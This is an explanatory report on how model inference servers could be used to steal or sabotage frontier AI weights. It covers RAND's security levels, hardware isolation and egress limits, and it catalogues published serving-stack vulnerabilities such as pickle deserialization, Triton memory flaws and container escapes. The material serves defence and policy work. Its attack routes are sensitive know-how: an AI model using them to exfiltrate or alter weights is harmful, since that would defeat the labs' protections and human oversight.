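# Inference servers as a route to stealing or sabotaging AI model weights

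## How a model is served and where its weights are exposed

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called its weights. A company sets them by training, which means adjusting them repeatedly until the model predicts text well, and this can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND points out that a thief can avoid this cost. Anyone with a copy of the weights needs only enough computing power to run them and some knowledge of the model's architecture to use the model without the company's rules or monitoring.

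Running a trained model to produce an answer is called inference, and the machines that do this for customers are inference servers. These servers hold the weights in usable form and also process data sent by strangers, a combination security engineers would rather avoid. The serving stack is all the software that runs from the user's request to the model's reply. A flaw in it could let a stranger take over a machine that holds the weights by sending it malicious data. People worry about this most at frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability.

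### One request, from the user to the reply

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a circuit board and asks what is wrong with it. The labs' own serving stacks are mostly private, so this request is easiest to follow through vLLM, an open-source inference engine (the program that loads the weights onto accelerators and schedules requests). *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving* (Majidi, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) studied five such frameworks in public code repositories and found that vLLM was the most popular and most widely adopted.

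The request should first reach a gateway, a separate server that checks the user's credentials, limits how often they can send requests, and forwards only permitted kinds of request. The gateway handles the user's raw message but doesn't need the weights. It matters because, according to vLLM's *Security* guide, the engine's own password check covers only part of its interface, leaving some functions that run the model or pause the server open to anyone who can reach them.

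The API server process then receives the web request, loads any media and tokenizes the text, according to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*. Tokenizing means cutting the text into short pieces and replacing each with a number. The photograph arrives as a compressed file, which a multimodal input handler unpacks into pixels. Image formats are complicated, and the user (or an attacker posing as one) chose every byte of the file.

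The API server does not load the weights. But in a typical deployment on one machine with four accelerators, vLLM runs six processes: one API server, one scheduler and four workers that hold the weights. Only a process boundary within a single operating system then separates the image decoder in the API server from the weights. How well that boundary protects them depends on whether the operator has given the API server's account permission to read the weight files or the memory of the other processes.

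The pixels then go through a vision encoder, a smaller neural network that turns an image into numbers the language model can process alongside text. The encoder has its own weights, far fewer than the language model's. It can run on the same server as the language model or on a separate one. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, calls a single server for both images and text the simpler and better default in the documentation for its Trainium chips. According to LMSYS's *EPD Disaggregation* (2026), the open-source engine SGLang can instead send images to dedicated encoder servers that hold vision weights and no language-model weights. vLLM's *Disaggregated Encoder* option and NVIDIA's serving framework, Dynamo, do something similar.

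Engineers built this split for speed. LMSYS found that it made the delay before the first word of the reply about six to eight times shorter under image-heavy load, but warns that it can slow things down when there are few images. The split also affects security. If the encoder machine also unpacks the image, as in SGLang's design, an attacker who exploits a bug in the image decoder lands on a machine that doesn't hold the language model's weights, though it has a network link to the machines that do.

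The scheduler handles many customers' requests at once, receiving their tokens and deciding which requests run at each step. Gordic explains in *Inside vLLM* that the engine joins the chosen requests into one long sequence and uses masks to stop each from drawing on the others' text. The scheduler does not hold weights, but it sends instructions to the processes that do.

Those processes are the workers, one per accelerator. They load the weights and compute with them, so they must be able to read them. A large model does not fit on one chip. vLLM's documentation gives the example of a model with 405 billion parameters, whose weights take up roughly 810 gigabytes, or about 50 gigabytes on each of 16 accelerators. An attacker who controlled one of those workers would find only a sixteenth of the model in its memory, but the storage from which the worker loaded its share usually holds the rest.

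The workers process the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generate the reply one token at a time (decoding). They keep intermediate results for earlier tokens in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. This cache is derived from customers' data and contains no weights, but it is stored in the same accelerator memory as the weights. By default, vLLM reuses cached blocks when two prompts begin with the same text, unless the operator adds a marker that separates groups of requests.

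Some operators run prefill and decoding on different machines and send the cache across the network. All traffic between machines in a vLLM cluster is insecure by default, and vLLM's developers tell operators to put the machines on an isolated network. The underlying PyTorch communication library sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections without authenticating them. An attacker who already has access to the isolated network therefore faces much weaker defences than one outside it.

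Finally, an output processor turns the new tokens back into text, checks whether the reply is finished, and passes it to the API server and the user. This step needs no weights. If the customer asked for a reply in a fixed format, a third-party library compiles the customer's specification into rules that restrict which tokens the model may produce. If the output contains a tool call, a parser has to recognise it, and other software then carries it out. A user can steer what the model writes, so the output deserves about as much suspicion as the input. vLLM's guide makes this point about its optional demonstration tool, which runs model-written code in a container that has no network isolation by default.

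### Why the weights must be decrypted

Companies encrypt weights in storage. RAND's framework recommends encryption even at its lowest security level, and at the next level it recommends 256-bit encryption with the keys kept in a dedicated management system. Encryption in storage protects well against the theft of a disk.

Encryption does much less against someone who controls the server. Inference consists mostly of multiplying the weights by numbers derived from the user's input, and an accelerator that multiplied the encrypted values would produce nonsense. The server also can't decrypt the weights only briefly. Gordic notes that every decoding step reads all of the model's weights to produce the next token, so they have to stay unencrypted in accelerator memory for as long as the server is answering users. Trusted execution environments, hardware-isolated areas of memory that even the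 machine's operator cannot read, are meant to protect the weights during this period.

### Vulnerabilities and how people describe them

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something its owner did not intend. One example is a login page that accepts an empty password. A publicly catalogued vulnerability has a CVE identifier. For example, CVE-2023-7018 is a flaw in Transformers, a library from the company Hugging Face that many developers use to load models. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, rates severity from 0 to 10. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take control of a server usually scores 9 or more, which counts as critical. According to RAND, almost 30,000 critical vulnerabilities were reported over the previous decade.

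The most important outcome here is remote code execution, an attacker's ability to run their own instructions on a machine over a network. ShellTorch, an exploit against the model server TorchServe, gave attackers this ability. One common cause is unsafe deserialization. Programs often pack objects into bytes for storage or transmission and rebuild them later, and some formats allow the bytes to contain code that runs during the rebuilding. Python's pickle format, long a popular way to save models, is the standard example. Another cause is a memory-safety flaw, a bug that lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. Heartbleed, a read flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that became public in 2014, leaked whatever happened to be in a server's memory, sometimes including secret keys.

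A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, used at least four. A 2017 RAND study found that a median of five years passed between an exploit developer finding a zero-day and an outsider finding the same one. Known flaws also cause a lot of damage. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a bug on an employee's home computer that could have been fixed more than two years earlier.

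### Theft, sabotage and imitation

An attacker who has broken into an inference server might want to steal the model's weights or sabotage the model. To steal the weights, the attacker has to read them and move a very large amount of data out of the building, which gives the defender a chance to notice the transfer or block it with an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave. Sabotage means changing what the served model does, for instance by altering the weights or tampering with replies on their way to users. The attacker needs the ability to make such a change, but the change may be small and doesn't require moving a large amount of data out.

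RAND's 2024 report covers theft and treats model integrity as important but out of scope, so its ratings do not automatically apply to sabotage. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working on the highest level of protection, gives sabotage more weight. Thiergart (2025, *Security*) argued in a talk that the incentive to sabotage rises steeply once rival countries have models of similar quality and use them to automate AI research. At that point there is less to gain from stealing a competitor's model and more from quietly slowing it down.

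Someone can also get much of a model's value without breaking in. In distillation, they send the model many ordinary queries and train a new model on the answers. In model extraction, they use the answers to work out the original model's weights. Researchers have recovered one layer of several OpenAI models this way through normal paid access, but that is a long way from the whole model. The experts RAND consulted gave views on full extraction that ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Neither method depends on a flaw in the serving software, so fixing every bug in it would not prevent either one.

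### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker might get at model weights. It sorted these attack vectors into nine categories:

- running unauthorized code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the security system altogether
- AI-specific attacks
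- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- unauthorized physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

Roughly eight of the 38 attack vectors directly involve serving software. Four make up the category of running unauthorized code, and they range from attacking outdated software to using a large supply of zero-days. Three are specific to AI: flaws in the machine-learning software itself, deliberate tampering with its suppliers, and prompts that trick a model into running code. The last is third-party code that a company builds into its own software.

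RAND expected machine-learning infrastructure to be more vulnerable than other software because the field is young and moves fast. However, the experts mostly agreed that they were very unsure how feasible the AI-specific attacks were. Even a perfectly secure serving stack would leave the other thirty or so attack vectors open, and RAND says explicitly that heavy investment against one category does not make up for a gap in another.

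The framework then matches five kinds of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5), with five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level describes a system that can probably withstand the corresponding attacker. RAND has not replaced this scheme, and its June 2024 revision made only minor additions and corrections. A follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), extends the scheme to research ideas and techniques, renames the original levels WSL1 to WSL5 (for "weight security level"), and reprints the attacker definitions unchanged.

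| Attacker | Comparable to | Budget for the operation | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an employee with access | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
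| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Several of the requirements apply directly to inference servers. At SL3, any code that touches the weights should offer only simple forms of access and use as little outside code as possible. A general-purpose serving stack includes image decoders, grammar compilers and communication libraries, so it fits this requirement poorly unless the operator isolates the part that handles weights. SL4 adds hardware limits on the output rate and protection for weights in use. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

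No lab publishes a full account of where it stands on this scale. Thiergart's personal estimate in May 2025 was that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4.

RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and that no one could yet achieve SL5. Its main remedy at SL5 is to keep the weights on a completely isolated network, but it makes an exception for production use, when a model is answering customers. For that case, RAND called for more research and suggested special hardware that would run the model without ever releasing the weights.

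*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first revision of a standard for SL5, the top security level. In a talk a year earlier, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could continue offering inference at all at SL5.

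## Three views of how much serving software matters

People who work on protecting model weights disagree about how much of the danger comes from flaws in serving software. This report groups their arguments roughly into three views, though the people who hold them are not always responding to one another. Some write for businesses that run open-source model servers, some for frontier labs, and some for model owners who want to run their models on a customer's machines. A few hold parts of more than one view, which is consistent because a lab can fix its server bugs, watch its outgoing traffic and buy better hardware. They mostly disagree about which of these to do first, and which a lab could rely on if the others failed.

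### Serving software is an exposed and under-tested way in

Researchers who look for bugs in model servers tend to hold this view. Put as strongly as they would put it, the case is:

1. A model server has to accept data from strangers, because answering them is its purpose. An attacker can simply sign up as a customer.
2. The software changes very fast and its developers compete on performance, so security auditing lags behind.
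3. Projects copy code from one another, so a single mistake can appear in several products at once.
4. Ordinary testing misses many of the failures, because they appear only when requests from several customers overlap.
5. The server sits beside the weights. Whoever takes it over may be able to copy the model, change its replies or move on to other systems.

Serving software is therefore a route to the weights that outsiders can reach and that defenders have not examined enough.

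The point about copying comes from Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running programs. It reported the same unsafe deserialization in several inference engines and named the pattern ShadowMQ. Oligo attributes the pattern to common practices in open-source AI rather than to careless developers. It says the community prizes performance, people routinely borrow components from other projects, and documentation rarely warns which functions are dangerous. AI coding assistants then repeat the common examples, whether or not they are safe. If Oligo is right about the cause, fixing individual flaws will not stop new ones from spreading the same way.

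RAND gives this view some support. It suggests that an attacker targeting machine-learning software may need less skill at finding vulnerabilities than usual, but more knowledge of machine learning. It also warns that even core tools from trusted, security-aware companies may be insecure.

In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that existing tests do not systematically explore what happens when valid requests overlap and share a cache or a scheduler. Model evaluations check whether answers are correct and safe, and interface tests check requests one at a time. Conventional fuzzers, which feed software large numbers of generated inputs to provoke failures, are good at finding crashes caused by malformed data. The researchers built their own fuzzer, GRIEF. They assume the attacker is an ordinary customer who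 sends only valid requests, which a filter for malformed data would not catch.

However, the failures they describe don't give anyone the weights. Instead, one customer's request corrupts another's answer, deprives other customers of service or crashes the server. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* connects server flaws to theft more directly. Wiz, a cloud security company, warns that an attacker who took over Triton, NVIDIA's open-source model server, could steal models and manipulate their replies, though its researchers don't claim to have done either. So the case that serving software is exposed is stronger than the case that an attacker who controls a server can copy the model.

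### A flaw in a server is neither the easiest way in nor enough

People who plan the defence of a whole company usually have a longer list of worries, and server bugs are only one item on it. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. An attacker needs only one way in, and a lab has many. They include stolen passwords, bribed employees, compromised suppliers, the cloud companies that host the servers, and forgotten copies of the weights.
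2. Some of these are easier than breaking into a well-run server, and fixing the server does nothing about them.
3. Breaking in is only part of a theft. The attacker still has to reach the weights, read them and move them out.
4. Frontier weights take up terabytes. Nobody can memorise them, and it is hard to send that much data anywhere unnoticed.
5. A lab that limits its outgoing data can therefore catch or stop a theft even after the intruder is inside.

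A lab should then spread its effort across all the routes and guard the exit, and not treat server bugs as the main problem.

RAND makes most of the argument that attackers have many routes to the weights besides the inference servers. The experts it interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. RAND also worries about extra copies of the weights, such as backups, leftover training files, or a copy that a researcher meant to delete. A thief who finds one of these doesn't need to attack the inference servers. RAND is particularly concerned about "break glass" access because it bypasses so many other defences. In an emergency, this access lets certain operations or legal staff reach sensitive material, sometimes including all the relevant encryption keys.

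Server flaws can still be easy to exploit, and whether other routes are easier depends a lot on the lab. RAND also notes that attackers can combine several methods, so a server flaw and a stolen password may be two steps in one operation rather than alternatives. It counts an attack method as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even when more steps remain.

A separate argument rests on the size of the weights. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls model weights "uniquely defensible" because they are too large to memorise or pass on in conversation, and harder than most secrets to move covertly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some research ideas, by contrast, can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and that such ideas are scattered across code, documents and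 people's heads. A lab can at least keep its weights in one place and monitor what leaves it.

Anthropic, the lab that makes Claude, built a defence on this idea. In May 2025 it announced egress limits on the secure environments that hold its weights. Its systems can block outgoing traffic that looks unusual. Anthropic hopes to make the limits so low that even a thief who had compromised much of the company's network would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being noticed. As a side benefit, imposing the limits forced the company to work out what data was leaving its systems and why.

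Anthropic called these controls preliminary at the time and described the very low limits as a goal. They were among more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The company's policy, as quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, covers criminal groups, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It does not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders whom a state has compromised. Insiders are one of the main reasons to look beyond server bugs, so this is a real gap between Anthropic's defence and RAND's list of threats.

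RAND reports a "heated debate" among its security experts over capping the output of systems that can access the weights. Some thought a cap would be an extremely useful defence that barely affected legitimate use, while others thought it would not work and would severely harm legitimate use. Anyone who expects attackers to get in, and relies on output caps to stop them taking the weights out, has to take a side in this debate.

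### Hardware should decide who can read the weights

Supporters of hardware isolation assume that someone will eventually break into the server. They want a design in which the intruder still can't read the weights:

1. Software as large as a serving stack will always contain flaws, and a capable attacker will know some of them before the defender does.
2. Attackers can also compromise the operating system, an administrator or the cloud host. The safety of the weights should not depend on trusting any of them.
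3. Hardware can enforce the boundary of a trusted execution environment, and other software on the machine cannot switch it off.
4. Hardware can also produce a signed statement of which code is running there. A separate service can check this attestation and refuse to release the decryption key to any other code.
5. The code inside the boundary can be simple and rarely change, so people can audit it properly.

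An attacker who broke into the rest of the server would then find only encrypted weights.

In RAND's report, the security researcher Mark Dowd puts the opening premise bluntly. Against a persistent attacker, he said, "the attack surface is the vulnerability", and finding a particular bug in it is a detail. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), bases a design on a similar assumption, that the attacker completely controls every machine and network resource outside the trusted execution environment. That attacker could be a bribed administrator or a dishonest cloud host as well as a stranger with an exploit. Hardware isolation therefore also addresses several of the other routes that worry RAND, although it would not protect a forgotten unencrypted copy of the weights.

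The experts RAND consulted disagreed about much else, but they overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, which means running computations inside this kind of protected hardware, was a strategic next step. In mid-2024, RAND considered it feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production.

NVIDIA has since published a reference design along these lines. The model arrives encrypted, and the key-release service lets the protected program read the weights only after the machine proves that nobody has tampered with its hardware or software. NVIDIA wrote the design for labs that want to run their models in a customer's data centre or cloud account, where the lab's main fear is that the customer's administrators will copy the model. A lab serving the public from its own machines has a further problem, because hostile data arrives in ordinary requests that the protected program has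 to process.

The supporters acknowledge this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in how the protected program parses its input could let an attacker run code inside the boundary or extract secrets from its memory. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable inference code as something its design does not protect against. The supporters' case therefore depends heavily on whether the protected code can stay simple. If a lab puts a whole inference engine inside the boundary, including image decoders, the engine's bugs will be inside the boundary too.

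RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a stricter design. It divides the data centre into rigorously separated parts, connected partly through data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. It also calls for minimal, purpose-built components and mathematical proofs that the protocols between the parts behave as intended. RAND says operators could build such a centre now with proven technology. But it would have limited connectivity and fixed software, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. Such a design fits poorly with how labs work today. Thiergart and colleagues, who are drafting the standard for the top security level, say that frontier AI development needs security standards that are updateable and optimised for productivity.

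Customers who want privacy may push labs towards hardware isolation anyway. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, another LessWrong post, argues that the same protected hardware can hide users' queries from the provider and keep the weights encrypted outside it. To steal the weights, a thief would have to break the same protections that guard the queries. The post gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027.

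### The questions that divide them

Most of the disagreement comes down to six questions.

- How common are serious flaws in serving software, and can a stranger reach them? A long list of published flaws helps the bug-hunters' case only if outsiders can get to them. A flaw that only machines on an isolated network can reach is much less useful to an attacker than one in the code that opens a customer's photograph.

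- Do attackers actually use these flaws? If intruders keep getting in with stolen passwords instead, that favours spreading the effort more widely. A lack of known cases is fairly weak evidence, however. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

- Does the public record apply to frontier labs? Oligo Security, Wiz and Zhao and colleagues all studied software that labs and other companies can download. The labs' private serving stacks may be better tested, or they may contain similar mistakes that fewer outsiders have had the chance to find.

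- Does control of a server give an attacker the weights? That depends on which process the attacker controls, what storage it can read and how much data can leave the network. If the answer is usually no, the number of bugs matters much less for theft.

- Is sabotage easier than theft? Anthropic makes its case for egress limits in terms of theft, and they do much less against a saboteur. If brief control of one server is enough to alter a model's replies, serving flaws would matter even at a lab whose weights could never leave the building.

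- What does hardware isolation add once customers' data has to go inside it? The benefit against a dishonest administrator or cloud host is fairly clear. Against a malicious request, it depends on how much of the serving stack a lab can keep outside the boundary, and on whether the software left outside can still change what customers receive.

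## Published flaws in model servers and machine-learning frameworks

Serious flaws in serving software are common. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 251 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and 688 repositories of software for training, deploying and connecting AI models, and found that the same mistakes often recur across projects. However, many of the best-documented flaws that allow remote code execution affect connections between the operator's own machines, which customers should never be able to reach. The main exceptions are a chain of flaws in NVIDIA's Triton server and several flaws in the code that decodes images and video.

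### Messages that can carry code

Engines written in Python often use pickle, the format that can carry hidden code, for messages between their processes. This is convenient, and fairly safe as long as only those processes can send messages. Anyone else who can send one may be able to run code on the machine without logging in.

In 2024, Oligo Security noticed that Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models, unpacked pickled messages from a network connection that required no login. Meta fixed the flaw (CVE-2024-50050) that October by switching to JSON, a text format that holds data but no code. Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Sarathi-Serve, a research framework from Microsoft. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ, after the ZeroMQ messaging library that all these projects used.

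Some developers had copied whole files. SGLang's developers noted at the top of their vulnerable file that they had adapted it from vLLM, and Modular's developers had borrowed from both projects. Oligo does not show that vLLM's developers took the mistake from Meta, so at least two teams may have made it independently.

NVIDIA responded by adding a cryptographic check that each message comes from a trusted sender. Modular replaced pickle. Its flaw had affected only servers with an experimental caching feature switched on, according to GitLab's *Modular Max Serve has Unsafe Deserialization vulnerability*. vLLM's developers made a newer engine the default. Oligo counts this as a fix, but The Hacker News, a security news site, points out that the old engine still had the flaw. When Oligo published its findings in late 2025, Sarathi-Serve had no fix and SGLang had incomplete ones.

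Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers. We can't infer the number of vulnerable model servers from this count, because plenty of software unrelated to AI uses ZeroMQ, and an open connection is dangerous only if the program behind it unpacks messages unsafely.

The mistake has kept recurring. The database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, records it in the engine LightLLM in February 2026 (*CVE-2026-26220*, 2026) and in a backup feature of SGLang in July (*CVE-2026-14890*, 2026). VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* reports it in the messages exchanged between servers running LMDeploy, another open-source serving toolkit. All of these flaws are in features that spread the work of serving over several machines. Engineers add such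 features mainly for speed and scale, and each one adds connections that someone has to secure.

Two such flaws in SGLang still had no official fix when Orca Security, a cloud security company, published its account of them. Igor Stepansky of Orca had reported them on 4 February 2026, and both scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. One affects servers that generate images or video, and the other affects servers that receive data from separate encoder machines. An operator has to switch these features on, so an ordinary text-only server was not exposed. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, contacted SGLang's maintainers several times and wrote a patch for them, but they never replied. Orca counted more than 20 places in SGLang's code that unpacked data in this unsafe way.

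The encoder flaw also weakens the case for using separate encoder machines to keep a hijacked image decoder away from the weights. In this configuration, the machine on the other side of the link would run code sent to it in a message, so the separation protected much less than it appeared to. An operator who relies on the separation for security also has to secure the link.

LMCache, an add-on that lets several workers share a key-value cache, had the same kind of flaw. It can run as a standalone server, and Yuval Moravchick of the software security company JFrog found that this server would unpack pickled messages from anyone who could connect to it. JFrog disclosed the flaw on 7 October 2026, before any fix existed, and scored it 9.8.

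The Hacker News reported in *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) that LMCache's default setup was safe from other machines because the server listened only to the computer it ran on. But LMCache's own example for deploying it on a cluster opened the server to every network the machine was on, and the official container images ran it with full administrator rights. By 16 October the developers had fixed the flaw with version 0.5.6, according to *LMCache* (2026), an entry in the security company OffSeq's vulnerability database. They replaced pickle with a safer format, restricted the example to the local machine and removed the administrator rights.

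Even a careful operator may not know which connections are open. vLLM's developers intended one of its internal connections for a private network and let operators set the private address it should use. But PyTorch, the library vLLM runs on, listened on every network anyway, according to *PYSEC-2026-567*, an entry in OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities. PyTorch's developers considered this behaviour intentional, so vLLM's developers had to work around it.

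A debugging tool caused a different problem in SGLang. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026), published in October, anyone who could reach the tool could run code in the scheduler without a login, but only if the operator had switched on the tool's network port. The flaw scored 9.2. In November, an intruder exploited an SGLang flaw to break into the servers of NEAR AI, a company that sells private inference (NEAR AI, 2026).

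### Memory errors

Wiz found three flaws in Triton that did not depend on pickle (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334). Triton's Python component splits its work between two processes, which exchange data through shared memory. Clients can also pass data to Triton through shared memory, which is faster than sending it over a network. Triton leaked information about the memory reserved for its own processes and did not properly keep clients out of it. Someone without a login could potentially combine the three flaws to take over the server.

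Wiz reported the chain on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released a fix, version 25.07, on 4 August. Wiz did not publish the last part of the attack, so outsiders can't fully check the claim of a complete takeover, but NVIDIA's own assessment supports it. Kovacs reports in *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models* that exploiting CVE-2025-23319 can lead to remote code execution. Two of the flaws were rated high and one medium. A company that fixes only critical flaws quickly would have postponed all three fixes, although Wiz considered the combination critical.

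A few weeks later, a second team, Ho Xuan Ninh and Tri Dang, demonstrated a flaw in the same area at the Pwn2Own hacking contest. It was a memory-safety flaw in the way Triton handles messages between its processes. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) gives 27 June as the date they reported it. An attacker would need to combine it with other flaws to run code. Two independent finds in six weeks suggest that few people had looked hard at this part of Triton.

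Remote customers don't need shared memory on the server, so a gateway that forwards only ordinary inference requests should block much of this route. An operator who gave untrusted users direct access to Triton would not have had that protection.

Many people run models on their own computers with llama.cpp, which is written in C and C++, languages prone to memory errors. *DEF CON 34* (Underhill, 2026) reported ten vulnerabilities in it in August 2026, including critical memory-safety flaws. In November the security company VulnCheck disclosed another, CVE-2026-137567, in an optional component that spreads a model over several machines. Anyone able to reach that component could crash the server or run code without logging in. The developers had released a fix two days before the disclosure, according to *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026). *CVE-2026-137567*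 (ThreatRoundup, 2026) listed no public exploit and no known attacks as of 26 November.

Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in the same component, which remained after a previous fix added one missing check but left other data unchecked. The project's issue tracker closed the report automatically because nobody had responded to it, so the developers may never have looked at the flaw.

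### Models that run code when an engine loads them

Some models come with their own Python code, which the engine runs to set up an unusual architecture. A model from a stranger can therefore contain an attack. vLLM has a setting that blocks such code, but its developers had trouble making it work everywhere.

They fixed one way around it (CVE-2025-66448) and then a broader one (CVE-2026-22807). Both fixes missed two files, which support the Nemotron VL and Kimi K2.5 models. Developers had hard-coded permission to run the model's code in those files, so vLLM ran it even when the operator had forbidden it. According to OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026), the flaw affected versions from 0.10.1 until it was fixed in 0.18.0. To exploit it, an attacker would need to get an operator to load a malicious model of one of these two types.

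Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944*, about the same flaw, lists two of the company's own AI products as affected. It advises operators to load only trusted models and to block access to untrusted model collections. This is sensible whatever the setting does, because operators then rely less on every part of the engine respecting it.

The problem extends beyond vLLM. In June, Underhill (2026) reported in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* that a Hugging Face flaw let malicious models run code. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traces 16,977 vulnerable models to about 21,000 references in more than 5,000 code repositories. Developers often relied on a framework's default security settings, and some explicitly turned the safeguards off. The references show that people build on these models, but not that anyone runs them in production.

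*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a study of security problems that developers reported in AI projects, likewise found frequent use of pickle. The most common problem was software incompatibility, which can affect security if a team delays an update because it would break something else.

A lab that serves only its own model doesn't need to load files from outsiders on its inference servers. It is more exposed on machines where staff try out other people's models. Cloud companies that run any model a customer supplies have a much harder problem, because loading untrusted files is part of the service.

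### Flaws that help an attacker go further

Many servers accept a link to an image instead of an upload, then fetch whatever the link points to. If the server doesn't check the address, a user can make it contact machines that only the operator should be able to reach. Engineers call this server-side request forgery, and LMDeploy had such a flaw in 2026. The flaw doesn't by itself run an attacker's code or reveal the weights. But operators often leave internal connections unprotected because they assume outsiders can't reach them, and this kind of flaw makes that assumption less safe.

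Container escapes matter later in an attack. A container runs a program in its own restricted environment while sharing the host machine's operating system. Operators use containers to keep programs apart, and NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives the programs inside access to the accelerators. Wiz has disclosed two flaws in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23266, that let a program break out of its container. It disclosed the second, which it named NVIDIAScape, in July 2025. Kovacs reports that an attacker could use NVIDIAScape to take full control of the host machine, and that Wiz considered it a serious threat to managed AI cloud services.

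An attacker must control a container before escaping from it. On a cloud service that runs customers' containers side by side, the attacker may only need to rent one. At a lab that runs only its own software, the attacker would first need another way in, such as a flaw in the inference engine. NVIDIA has fixed both flaws, but an operator who relies on containers alone to separate the serving stack from the weights is depending on software that has failed at least twice.

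### Who could reach these flaws

The table sorts the main cases by the access an attacker would need. "API user" means someone who sends requests to the server's web interface, assuming the gateway forwards them. Some scores use version 3 of CVSS and others use version 4. The table omits container escapes because an attacker would first need a foothold on the machine.

| Who could reach it | Flaw | Severity | Precondition | Worst effect | Fix |
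|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API user | Triton chain, August 2025 | Two high, one medium | Python component in use; no login | Attacker runs code | 25.07 |
| API user | vLLM crash, CVE-2026-105756 | 6.5 | vLLM connected to a standalone LMCache server | Engine crashes | 0.30.0 |
| API user | LMDeploy memory exhaustion, CVE-2026-137657, November 2026 | 7.5 | Proxy for distributed serving in use; no login | Server runs out of memory | None up to 0.18.0 |
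| Someone on the internal network | Llama Stack, CVE-2024-50050 | 6.3 or 9.3 | Connection reachable; no login | Attacker runs code | October 2024 |
| Someone on the internal network | vLLM, CVE-2025-30165 | 8.0 | Older engine in use | Attacker runs code | Newer engine by default |
| Someone on the internal network | TensorRT-LLM, CVE-2025-23254 | 8.8 or 9.3 | Connection reachable; no login | Attacker runs code | 0.18.2 |
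| Someone on the internal network | Modular Max Server, CVE-2025-60455 | No score listed | Experimental caching feature on | Attacker runs code | 25.6 |
| Someone on the internal network | SGLang, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060 | 9.8 each | Image generation or separate encoders on; no login | Attacker runs code | None when Orca published |
| Someone on the internal network | LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 | 9.8 | Standalone server open to other machines; no login | Attacker runs code | 0.5.6 |
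| Someone on the internal network | SGLang, CVE-2026-111391 | 9.2 | Debugging port on; no login | Attacker runs code | None up to 0.5.22 |
| Someone on the internal network | llama.cpp, CVE-2026-137567 | 9.3 or 9.8 | Multi-machine component on; no login | Attacker runs code | Build b12658 |
| Supplier of a model | vLLM, CVE-2026-4944 | 8.8 | Operator loads a malicious model of one of two types | Attacker runs code | 0.18.0 |

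Several flaws from autumn 2026 could only stop the service. The LMDeploy flaw in the table, which OffSeq listed on 26 November, lets an attacker use up the server's memory. Ferris's *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (2026) describes a similar problem on vLLM servers that run a particular family of vision models. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-112082* (2026) records another denial-of-service flaw, in SGLang's scheduler. These flaws can cost a company money and annoy its customers, but they don't help anyone steal a model.

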